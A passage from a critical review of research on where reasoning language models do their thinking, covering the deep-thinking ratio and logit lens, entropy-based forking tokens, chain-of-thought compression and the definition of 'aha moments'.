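The paper's explanation of ρ contradicts its equation. The paper states that a lower ρ confines the late layers to "a narrower band" and so reduces the ratio. Under the equation, lowering ρ from 0.95 to 0.8 in a 36-layer model widens the band from the last two layers to the last eight, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. The statement would be correct under the paper's pseudocode, which uses 1 − ρ in place of ρ. But with ρ = 0.85, the pseudocode would also count every token that settles at layer 6 or later. The paper's two sample responses from GPT-OSS-120B have ratios of 13.9% and 19.0%, so more than four-fifths of their tokens would have to settle in the first five layers. The experiments therefore probably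 followed the equation, but anyone who rebuilds the measure from the pseudocode will get a quite different one.

The choice of distance matters more. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with two alternatives for GPT-OSS-120B-medium:

| Distance | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance between activations | 0.633 | 0.172 |
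| Kullback-Leibler divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

Using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard way to compare two probability distributions, reverses the sign of the AIME 2025 result. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the divergence's numerical instability. The threshold may also be responsible, because they kept g at 0.5 although the divergence has no upper limit. In the ten-layer example, the divergence is still about 1.1 nats at layer 8, so the token would settle at layer 10.

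### Choosing responses by their first 50 tokens

Think@n uses the ratio to choose which responses to finish. For each question, the model starts 48 responses, and the software computes the ratio over the first 50 tokens of each. The model finishes only the 24 with the highest ratios, and the most common answer among them becomes the final answer. Because Think@n compares responses to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain its results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a vote among all 48 responses, for Think@n, and for the same procedure with self-certainty in place of the ratio.

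| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Think@n | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B-medium, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B-medium, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B-medium, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B-medium, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
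| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

Think@n is never less accurate than the full vote and uses about half the compute. Dropping any 24 responses would save as much compute, so only the accuracy is evidence for the ratio.

Chen and colleagues chose the 50-token prefix after comparing six lengths on AIME 2025. It scored 94.7%, prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens scored between 92.0% and 92.7%, and the full response scored 94.0%. The headline gain on that benchmark is 2 points over the full vote's 92.7%, which is less than one problem out of 30. Another table in the paper lists the full vote at 90.0%. For the same model, the gains on the three benchmarks not used to choose the prefix length are 0.6, 0 and 0.9 points.

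The short prefix also makes it harder to interpret the ratio as effort. The average AIME 2025 response from GPT-OSS-120B-medium is about 6,400 tokens, so a 50-token prefix covers less than 1% of it. The two sample responses begin with the model saying it needs to interpret the geometry and then set up coordinates. Something in such an opening may predict a correct answer, but it can hardly measure how much work the model does in the rest of the response.

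### Effort, confidence and length

Even a perfect correlation with accuracy would not establish that the ratio measures effort. Hard problems demand more effort and produce more wrong answers, so a measure of effort could easily correlate negatively with accuracy. Self-certainty, a measure of confidence, predicts accuracy nearly as well as the ratio does.

Another possible explanation is length. In most settings shorter responses were more often correct, and preferring them gives an average correlation of 0.594. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B-low, whose longer responses did better on three of the four benchmarks. Across the other seven variants, the average correlation is 0.75 for preferring short responses and 0.67 for the ratio. The ranking of the two predictors therefore depends on one variant out of eight, but this doesn't make length the better predictor, because leaving out a variant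 after seeing the table is a forking path too. GPT-OSS-120B-low is also evidence that the ratio captures more than brevity, because the ratio's correlation stayed positive on all three benchmarks where longer responses did better.

Chen and colleagues do not report the ratio's correlation with accuracy among responses of similar length. Controlling for length can change a result considerably. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared the number of dimensions a model's activations occupy as it reasons with the difficulty of the problem. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.18 after a correction for length. For a second measure of dimensionality, the correlation went from −0.41 to 0.03.

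The strongest evidence against the effort interpretation is that GPT-OSS-120B has a lower deep-thinking ratio at higher reasoning levels, although it writes more and answers more accurately. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens and so needs less depth for each. If so, the ratio measures effort per token, and total effort can rise while the ratio falls. They also warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or modes.

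In the heatmap of a GPT-OSS-120B response, the answer "13" settles late when it first appears and earlier when the model repeats it. This favours the effort interpretation, since it is what we would expect if the model had to work out the answer the first time and could then copy it. The word's frequency in ordinary text cannot explain the difference, because the word is the same each time. But this is a single example, and a repeated answer is also easier to predict.

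### Settling depth in other models

In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) applied the ratio to three other models with the same values of 0.5 and 0.85. They required a prediction to stay close to the final one after settling, which can only move the settling depth later. They also applied the model's final normalisation before the unembedding matrix, a step missing from Chen and colleagues' formula. They think the ratio picks out too many tokens to be informative on its own.

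Yauw and colleagues therefore combined the settling layer with a second measure, which finds tokens whose final activations carry an unusual amount of information about the correct answer. Between 63% and 94% of those tokens were also deep-thinking tokens, depending on the model and task. They conclude that tokens crucial to reasoning also take more computation. But if 80% of all tokens are deep-thinking tokens, about 80% of any random selection will be too, so the overlap means little unless it is compared with the overall share.

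That share varies widely between models. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured settling depth in six open models in November. Hu counts a token as settled at the layer where the final top candidate takes the lead and keeps it, regardless of the rest of the distribution. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the median token settled at about layer 21 of 24, which is where the late layers begin under Chen and colleagues' settings. If half of a model's tokens count as deep-thinking tokens, the label no longer identifies unusual effort.

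The differences between models may partly reflect the text they produced. Hu ran nine prompts and always took the most likely next token, which often makes models repeat themselves. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 distinct tokens. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which could explain why this model's predictions settled earliest. But GPT-OSS-20B was the most repetitive model on one of the prompts, and its predictions still settled latest overall.

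### How much of the network does a prediction need?

Computation density is another way to estimate how much work a prediction takes. The researcher represents the model as a graph, in which the edges are operations that carry information from one internal state to the next, then removes most of the edges and checks how closely the remaining ones reproduce the full model's prediction. A prediction is sparse if a few edges are enough to reproduce it closely and dense if it takes many.

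Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues reached opposite conclusions with this approach within a few months. In February 2026, *Sparse or Dense?* reported that computation in 13 models was generally dense. In one of them, OLMo2-7B, about 30% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token but little more. In May, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* found "pervasive sparsity" in ten models, with about 0.1% of the edges enough to recover the most likely token.

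Much of the difference comes from how the two studies selected edges. The February study kept every connected edge whose signal exceeded a fixed threshold. The May study compared each edge with the others leading into the same state and added the most important ones first. Both rules are reasonable, but the May result is more informative because a small set of edges that reproduces a prediction proves that a larger set is unnecessary. It shows that the February study overestimated how much computation the most likely token needs.

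Other findings hardly changed. Inputs that required dense computation in one model tended to require it in others, with average correlations of 0.48 in February and 0.52 in May. Rare words took more computation than common ones in both studies. Density was also higher when the next-token prediction was more uncertain, but the correlations were weak, between 0.06 and 0.28 in February and 0.04 and 0.37 in May.

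In the May study, operations in the early and early-middle layers of Qwen3-14B-Base made up about 80% of the edges in the smallest sufficient set, while later layers mostly refined the probabilities. The operations that determine the most likely token may therefore take place well before the logit lens can detect the result.

### Late work or a poor reading

Training fits the unembedding matrix only to the output of the last layer, but the logit lens uses it at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a critical limitation, because the method assumes a middle layer already stores information in the final layer's format. If it doesn't, a prediction can appear to settle late only because the format changes late. The paper also notes that the logit lens is correlational, so it cannot show that the late layers caused the change.

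The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses the problem of format by learning a separate linear adjustment for each layer. These adjustments are trained to predict the model's final output, so they partly reflect what later layers will do. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens instead for this reason. It aims to find out how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly, which is a narrower question than how much work the model has done.

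Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, show that the layer at which a prediction appears to settle depends heavily on the reading method. They ran the state at an intermediate layer through the model's own remaining layers. The state could still draw on earlier positions in the text, but those positions could no longer exchange information with each other. In SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, these readings agreed with the model's top token over roughly the last 80% of the layers on average. Readings from the logit lens, and from a variant called the Jacobian lens, did so over at most the last 11%.

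The last 80% of the layers are not necessarily idle, because the method of Gu and colleagues uses them to produce its reading. An early layer can determine the prediction while later layers still have to compute it, just as the numbers in a sum determine the answer before anyone adds them up. But their results indicate that the logit lens gives inaccurate readings in the middle layers. Halfway through OLMo3-7B, the direction that the lens associates with a token is on average 75 degrees from the direction that changes the token's score, and 90 degrees would mean the two were unrelated.

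Research on how models use their depth also gives reason to doubt that late changes in a prediction reflect hard thinking. According to Kervadec and colleagues' summary, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found that skipping the second half of the layers has little effect on what a model computes for tokens beyond the next one. This suggests that late layers mainly refine the immediate prediction. A token may therefore settle late because its probabilities needed more refining, whether or not it was a difficult step in the reasoning.

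The tuned lens could help separate these explanations. Its linear adjustment can correct a difference in format but cannot carry out most of the computation in the remaining layers, so a token that still settled late would be a better candidate for real computation in the late layers. Chen and colleagues do not report their ratio with the tuned lens. Gu and colleagues left the tuned lens out of their comparison because it is trained to match the same output they use to score each method.

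## Do uncertain tokens mark the steps that matter?

Next-token entropy avoids the problems of the logit lens because it depends only on the model's final prediction. Wang and colleagues use it to find "forking tokens", the 20% of tokens where the model is least certain what comes next. They report that a model can learn as much from these tokens alone as from all tokens, and sometimes more.

The training result is fairly solid, but it doesn't show that the model thinks hardest at uncertain tokens. Whether a token is useful for training, whether the model needs it to reach the answer, and whether the model does its thinking there are separate questions. In the pencil example, the entropy at "37" was only 0.10. Training would usually change little there, because the model is already almost certain. Yet "37" is the answer, and the model must have finished the subtraction by the time it wrote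 it.

### Words at the forks

Wang and colleagues sampled tokens from Qwen3-8B's work on AIME problems. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means that one option had nearly all the probability. They averaged each word's entropy over all its occurrences, left out words that occurred 100 times or fewer, and listed the 100 words with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. Connectives and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose", had the highest averages, while word endings, bits of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest.

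This list shows which words tend to be uncertain, but not what most forking tokens are, because the definition of a forking token applies to individual positions rather than words. A common word with moderate average uncertainty can fill many positions in the top fifth without making the list, and rare words can't make it at all.

The team also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks the next token, using one setting for uncertain positions (entropy above 0.672) and another for the rest. Lowering it at the uncertain positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the uncertain positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense.

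Some of this follows from arithmetic. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the model gives "37" a probability of 98%, that rises only to 99.96%, while the leading option at "Wait" goes from 40% to 53%. Doubling the temperature raises the chance of a wrong number in place of "37" from 2% to 12.5%. In a trace with 800 such tokens, the expected number of errors would rise from 16 to 100. The experiment shows that models tolerate randomness at uncertain positions and can benefit from it, but we would expect added randomness to do harm at near-certain positions regardless of where the thinking happens.

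### Training on the uncertain fifth

The training experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that trained only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks and the gains on the two AIME sets in percentage points.

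| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 7.71 | 11.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 5.21 | 4.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Training on only the bottom 80% made the 8B model much worse. The advantage of the top 20% doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. Using the top 10% or 50% instead made little difference to the 8B model, and for the larger models the top 10% was only slightly worse. The 32B model trained on forking tokens also did better on programming problems, although its training data was mostly mathematics. The most uncertain positions stayed largely the same during training, with 87% of the final top 20% also in the base model's top 20%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 20%.

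The experiment did not include a model trained on a random 20% of tokens. That comparison would show whether the gain comes from choosing uncertain tokens or from training on fewer tokens. The models trained on forking tokens also wrote longer responses (for the 32B model, an average of 7,227 tokens instead of 5,849), which may account for some of the gain.

Uncertain tokens also matter more in training for a mathematical reason. When training reinforces a token that had probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The average of 1 − p over the tokens the model might pick is 0.04 for two candidates at 98% and 2%, and 0.70 for four candidates at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Uncertain tokens therefore provide most of the learning signal, whatever their role in the reasoning. This explains why ignoring the other tokens does little harm, but not why it helps the larger models.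 Wang and colleagues think ignoring them encourages these models to explore more.

### Information peaks at "So" and "Hmm"

A different measure identified similar words. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model's activations at each token reveal about the correct answer. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to calculate for long vectors, so they used a substitute that measures statistical dependence. They applied it only to the last layer and chose one of its settings, the kernel width, by searching a range from 50 to 400.

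They defined a peak as any value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, a standard rule for spotting outliers. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens in the six reasoning models they tested. But this rule finds outliers in almost any data. It flags 0.35% of values from a normal distribution and 4.8% of values from an exponential one, even though neither has special moments. The number of peaks is therefore not evidence that anything unusual happens at them.

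Comparing reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from gives better evidence. The reasoning model had taller peaks in all five pairs, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The average peak rose from 3.4 to 4.5 interquartile ranges above the median for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 2.55 to 2.60 for Qwen2.5-32B.

Qian and colleagues call the words at the peaks "thinking tokens". In several models, the most common were "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay". In QwQ-32B, they included "To", "the" and "we", which hardly express reflection. Many of these words open sentences, so the peaks may partly mark where sentences begin.

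The paper also proves that a model can make fewer errors if its activations carry more information about the answer. However, the proof sums only the information that each token adds to what earlier tokens provided. The measured peaks don't separate new information from old, so a peak could repeat information that was available 50 tokens earlier.

To test whether the words matter, Qian and colleagues set the probability of some thinking tokens to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell considerably, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. This shows that the model relies on being able to write these words. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of the 100,000 or more tokens in a typical vocabulary are rare, and blocking random ones would do little unless they were about as common as "So". Also, a model that couldn't write "Wait"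 sometimes wrote "But wait" instead. Accuracy occasionally improved as the researchers blocked more words.

### Other definitions find other tokens

An entropy cut-off of 0.672 includes some trivial choices. If a model is equally likely to write "So" or "Thus", the entropy is 0.693, so the position counts as a fork even though both words lead to the same next step.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens that guide the reasoning. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Every token in a phrase from these groups, such as "let's try a different approach", counts as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the top 30% of tokens by entropy, but fewer than 10% of those were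 planning tokens.

The second figure is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose 3% of all tokens are planning tokens, 60% of these have high entropy, and 30% of all tokens have high entropy. Planning tokens would then make up 6% of the high-entropy group, since 0.03 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.06. That is below 10% but twice their share of all tokens. So a high-entropy token can be more likely than average to be a planning token, even if high entropy is a poor way to identify one.

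Planning tokens are also useful for training. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained on all tokens but increased the credit for planning tokens in successful attempts and reduced their penalty in failed ones. Compared with ordinary training, this raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy from 68.5% to 73.1% on AIME 2024 and from 60.0% to 65.1% on AIME 2025. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved on four benchmarks and got worse on two. Favouring either the uncertain fifth of tokens or a much smaller set of phrases can improve training, so an improvement doesn't show that the favoured tokens are the one place where reasoning happens.

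Under a third definition, from *Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026), the most frequent forking tokens were letters, digits and signs such as "=" and "+" rather than connectives. The method lets a model write up to 2,048 tokens, chooses a position in that text, samples 32 new continuations from there and takes the most common final answer. On AIME 2024, 83% of the chosen positions were in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one.

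Al-Khalili and colleagues say Fork-Think picks the position where the model is least confident, but the formula in their paper does the opposite. It averages the log-probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens and picks the position with the lowest average. The average is highest, at −2.30, when all ten tokens have a probability of 0.1. It falls to −6.22 when one token has a probability of 0.991 and the other nine have 0.001 each. So if the software follows the formula, Fork-Think picks positions where one token is nearly certain, which would explain why it finds the symbols that Wang and colleagues placed at the bottom of their list.

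Opposite rules for choosing where to fork can give the same accuracy. With DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, forking at the point with the lowest average, the highest average or the highest entropy gave 86.0%, as did sampling all 32 responses from the beginning. A rule based only on the most likely token gave 82.6%, a difference of about one problem in 30. Voting among 32 continuations can apparently offset much of the effect of a badly chosen fork.

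### Swapping a token and continuing

A more direct way to find a fork is to replace the token and see what happens. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, did this for a task in which a model decides whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact. Their test has four steps:

1. Select the positions with the highest entropy in a response.
2. At each position, replace the token with each of several likely alternatives.
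3. Let the model continue several times from each replacement.
4. Count the position as a fork if, for any alternative, the share of continuations with a different final answer exceeds a threshold.

This removes false forks such as "company" versus "company's". The remaining tokens depended on the model's training. When the model was trained on human-written explanations and then with reinforcement learning, they included "different", "not" and "annual", which relate to the task. When it was trained with reinforcement learning alone, they were mostly general words such as "but", "if" and "because".

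The test starts from high-entropy positions, so it can't find forks at low-entropy positions. Changing a digit in the middle of a calculation could completely alter the answer, but the test doesn't include that change if the model gave the original digit a very high probability.

It also lacks a comparison with continuations that keep the original token. Suppose the final answer changes in 30% of continuations regardless of the token. With ten continuations per alternative and a threshold of 50%, a harmless replacement passes about 5% of the time. With five alternatives, at least one passes about 22% of the time. Pang and colleagues could correct for this by also continuing from the original token and counting only the difference in how often the answer changes.

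### Deleting sentences at random

Researchers also use entropy to decide which parts of a reasoning trace are important enough to keep when they shorten it. In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, using entropy to choose which whole sentences to remove worked no better than removing them at random.

The researchers tested two models from each of three families, gpt-oss, Gemma-4 and Qwen3, on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. Each model wrote up to eight traces per question. The researchers kept between 1% and 90% of a trace, left the remaining pieces in their original order and made the model answer immediately. At each length, every method of choosing what to keep retained the same number of tokens. A method's score is its accuracy relative to that of the full trace, averaged across all the lengths, so a score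 of 1 means no loss.

For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, when at least half of the trace was removed, keeping random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of the full accuracy. Keeping sentences with high average entropy preserved 60% to 89%, and keeping those with low average entropy preserved 40% to 79%. Keeping low-entropy sentences beat random selection by at least 0.01 in only seven of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. It was never better by more than 0.02, and at worst it trailed by 0.14. Keeping high-entropy sentences beat random selection in three combinations, by at most 0.03.

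These small gains are hard to distinguish from noise. The study's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the traces as independent, even though up to eight come from the same question. It is therefore safer to conclude that there is no reliable advantage than that there is no advantage anywhere.

The results also differed between models, so a study that tested only one could easily have reached a confident but wrong conclusion. When the researchers kept 30% of the trace or less, keeping low-entropy sentences worked better than keeping random ones for Qwen3-14B on four of six benchmarks, by up to 0.07. For gpt-oss-20b, it worked worse on all six, by up to 0.36.

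### Digits and borrowed activations

The result was different for single tokens. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 0.52 with random tokens kept and 0.32 higher with the lowest-entropy tokens kept instead. Qwen3-14B and the smaller Gemma model showed similar gains on mathematics, but the two gpt-oss models did not. On science questions and logic puzzles, the advantage was small or absent for most models.

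*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* attributes the gain to digits. When a number comes next, the model has few options, so digits tend to have low entropy. They also carry much of the content in mathematics. To separate the effect of low entropy from that of digits, the researchers compared low-entropy tokens with digits alone and with low-entropy tokens other than digits.

The first comparison did not support the explanation, because both new selections did very badly. One shortened trace was little more than strings such as "1112123331333", which the model couldn't interpret. The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on the full trace, saved its activations at every layer, and inserted the saved activations at the positions of the kept tokens. The model still received only those tokens, but each now had the internal state it had in the full trace. The table shows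 how much of a trace each method had to keep to preserve 90% of the full accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

| Tokens kept | Text only | With original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100% | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, no digits | 100% | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

With the original activations, selecting digits worked best, and selecting low-entropy tokens without digits worked far worse than selecting tokens at random. This is good evidence that selecting low-entropy tokens works in mathematics mainly because it picks out digits. On the science questions, where numbers matter less, no method clearly beat random selection.

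The activations at a digit include information that attention has gathered from earlier in the trace, so they can hold the results of computation done at other tokens. The patching result therefore doesn't show that the model does its computation at the digits. Even a random third of the tokens was enough once the activations were patched in.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before this comparison, researchers disagreed about whether to discard or keep the low-entropy parts of a trace. According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*, Li and colleagues removed 80% of the low-entropy steps without losing accuracy, while Huang and colleagues found that removing high-entropy tokens could improve accuracy.

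Both results are possible because traces contain much redundant text. If a model can lose half of a trace and still answer correctly, a method that removes half can look successful whichever half it removes. Only a random baseline can show whether the choice mattered, and most of the earlier studies had none. They also relied heavily on mathematics, where digits give low-entropy tokens an advantage. In addition, Li and colleagues removed whole steps, while Huang and colleagues removed tokens.

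Li and colleagues' method did better than a random baseline, which redundancy alone can't explain. They used 50 problems and a 7B DeepSeek model, from a family that the later study did not test, so their result may be specific to that model or partly luck. The result can also depend on whether the comparison removes equal numbers of steps or equal numbers of tokens, because their 80% of low-entropy steps contained only 45% of the tokens.

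None of this contradicts the training result. Wang and colleagues left every trace intact and chose only which tokens the model learned from. Training on a token can improve the model a great deal even if that token, once written, isn't needed to reach the answer.

### Separating the sources of entropy

The three uncertainties that Papamichalis and Ruane distinguish within entropy explain part of the confusion. If s is the total probability of connectives and formatting, then

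H = H(s) + s × H(connectives) + (1 − s) × H(content).

H(s) is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next. The formula shows how the start of a new thought with a content entropy of 0.08 can rank above a calculation with 1.34. Suppose the new thought has an even chance of starting with a connective, and five connectives are equally likely. Its total is 0.69 + 0.80 + 0.04 = 1.53. If the calculation has a 2% chance of starting with one particular connective, its total is 0.10 + 0 + 1.31 = 1.41.

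Ordinary entropy and content entropy often rank tokens differently in real models. When a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote its own traces, only 57% to 59% of the tokens in the top fifth by ordinary entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the overlap was 16%.

Connectives can still affect the content that follows, as Wang and colleagues suggested. In the distilled model, knowing which connective came next reduced the uncertainty about the first content token after it by 0.81 nats, more than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin toss. A choice between "so" and "but" can have this effect even when a choice between "so" and "thus" does not.

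Papamichalis and Ruane also found a problem in the deletion tests that affected their own results. They removed the boxed final answer from each trace, but models often state the answer in ordinary text before boxing it. When they kept the last quarter of a trace, it still contained the correct answer in 79% of cases, so the model could copy it. They repeated the tests after deleting the final sentence and every statement of the correct answer. The table gives the distilled model's accuracy on GSM8K when they kept half of the tokens. Surprisal measures how unexpected the actual token was. Using entropy instead gave nearly the same results on the original traces.

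| Half kept | Original trace | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Highest content surprisal | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random single tokens | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| Random continuous block | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| Last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| Whole trace | 75.5% | 41.2% |

In this model, the ending seemed important mostly because the model could copy the answer from it. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the ending was still much better than a random block after the answer was removed. With the answer removed, no method of scoring individual tokens beat a random continuous block in any of the five settings.

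According to Papamichalis and Ruane, earlier deletion studies, including *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*, did not remove these restated answers. The strong result for digits may therefore partly come from copying, since the kept digits can include the answer. Their own correction misses paraphrased answers and can delete real final steps, and they tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

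### Tokens or sentences

The success of continuous blocks suggests that single tokens may be the wrong unit for studying what a model needs. A sentence preserves the relations between its words, but choosing sentences has problems too. For example, averaging entropy over each sentence favours short sentences. Suppose "Wait" has an entropy of 1.28 and every other token has 0.05. A 4-token sentence that starts with "Wait" averages 0.36, and a 20-token sentence that starts with it averages 0.11, although both contain the same fork.

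In Thought Anchors, Bogdan and colleagues instead replace whole sentences and resample the answers. Thought Branches, a 2025 follow-up, also works with sentences and resampling. This approach handles synonyms better than entropy does, because a replacement that means the same thing doesn't count as a change. It can also find an important sentence even if the model was certain of every word in it. But it can't identify which word in the sentence made the difference, and researchers have to decide when two sentences mean the same thing.

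Bogdan and colleagues also rank sentences by how much attention they receive from later text, and that ranking depends on how researchers treat connectives. Papamichalis and Ruane scored sentences this way twice, once with all attention and once with attention to content only. The two rankings were similar overall (rank correlation 0.75), but the top-ranked sentence differed in 40% of problems.

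## What counts as a moment of insight in a reasoning trace?

The best-known event in localisation claims is the "aha moment", in which a model seems to notice that its approach is failing and finds a better one. The term spread in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model called R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text.

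The paper illustrates the aha moment with one trace from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to rethink its approach. But the new attempt also starts by squaring both sides, and the printed trace ends before the answer. The trace shows a change of tone but no new method, and readers can't tell whether the pause helped.

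A single trace also doesn't show how common such moments are. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, warned that "qualitative cherry-picking" often hides the weaknesses behind celebrated successes of this kind.

### Counting "wait"

Other researchers soon questioned whether reinforcement learning had created the behaviour. In February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues examined smaller imitations of R1-Zero in *There May not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), they found self-reflection before reinforcement learning began. A month later, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reported the same for R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in responses to a set of 500 mathematics questions. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

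Part of the disagreement is about what to count:

- *SRPO* (2025) counts a response as an "aha response" if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "wait", "but" and "maybe". By this measure, reflection was rare early in training and grew steadily.
- *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) has the language model GPT-4o look for backtracking, verification, subgoals and the listing of cases.
- *VisualThinker* describes the aha moment as self-reflection together with longer responses.

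How often a model writes "wait" after reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word through the training of open models, including 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that hardly used it. In 17 of these runs, the rate stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, although accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. In OLMo-3, the rate jumped from 0.04 to 4.03 during a middle stage of training whose data included reasoning traces, and reinforcement learning later raised it from 4.9 to 12.4. A model can therefore get better at reasoning without writing "wait" more often, and a rise in the word doesn't prove that the model has acquired a new skill.

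### Three conditions for an "aha" moment

In January 2026, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, proposed a stricter definition. They first define a shift, which requires both a cue such as "wait" and a material change of plan. An "aha" moment then occurs for a given problem at a given checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in training) if three conditions hold:

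1. **Prior failure.** At every earlier checkpoint, the share of right answers is below δ₁.
2. **Prior stability.** At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces with a shift is below δ₂.
3. **Performance gain.** At this checkpoint, accuracy among traces with a shift exceeds accuracy among all traces by more than δ₃.

Each threshold defaults to 1/8, and the model writes eight traces per problem at each checkpoint, so no trace from an earlier checkpoint can be correct or contain a shift. The event is called a moment, but it is defined for a problem at a checkpoint rather than for a point in one trace. DeepSeek's single example can't be tested against this definition.

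Suppose the model produces these results on one problem:

| Checkpoint | Right answers | Traces with a shift | Right answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Step 50 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Step 100 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

At step 100, accuracy is 100% among the shifted traces and 50% overall. The gain of 50 points is well above the 12.5-point threshold, so this counts as an "aha" moment. If one trace at step 50 had been correct, accuracy there would have been 1/8, which is not below 1/8, and step 100 would no longer count. Raising δ₁ to 2/8 would make it count again. An early shift would also disqualify it, through δ₂, and setting δ₃ at 0.5 would disqualify it whatever happened earlier. The result also depends on reading the first two thresholds as "below", because an appendix describes them as maximum values, which would allow exactly 1/8.

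The first condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on. At the twentieth checkpoint, all 152 earlier traces must be wrong. If each had only a 1% chance of being right, all of them would be wrong 22% of the time (0.99^152). The definition would therefore make late events rare even if insight were common.

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro add a bootstrap test to guard against luck. The software repeatedly draws eight traces at random from the original eight, with replacement, and recalculates the gain. The event counts only if the gain is above zero in about 95% of the draws. Under the paper's formula, a draw without shifted traces shows no gain. In the example, 2.3% of draws contain none of the three shifted traces ((5/8)^8), and the event passes. With only two shifted traces the figure would be 10%, and with one 34%, so the event would fail in either case.

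In each of the five mathematics examples in the paper's appendix, the only shifted trace is also the only correct one, so all five would fail this test. Two of the examples list impossible answers that the study counted as correct: −1/27 for a sum of absolute values and −1/8 for a sum of two positive numbers. Either the scoring or the printed answers must be wrong.

### A million traces

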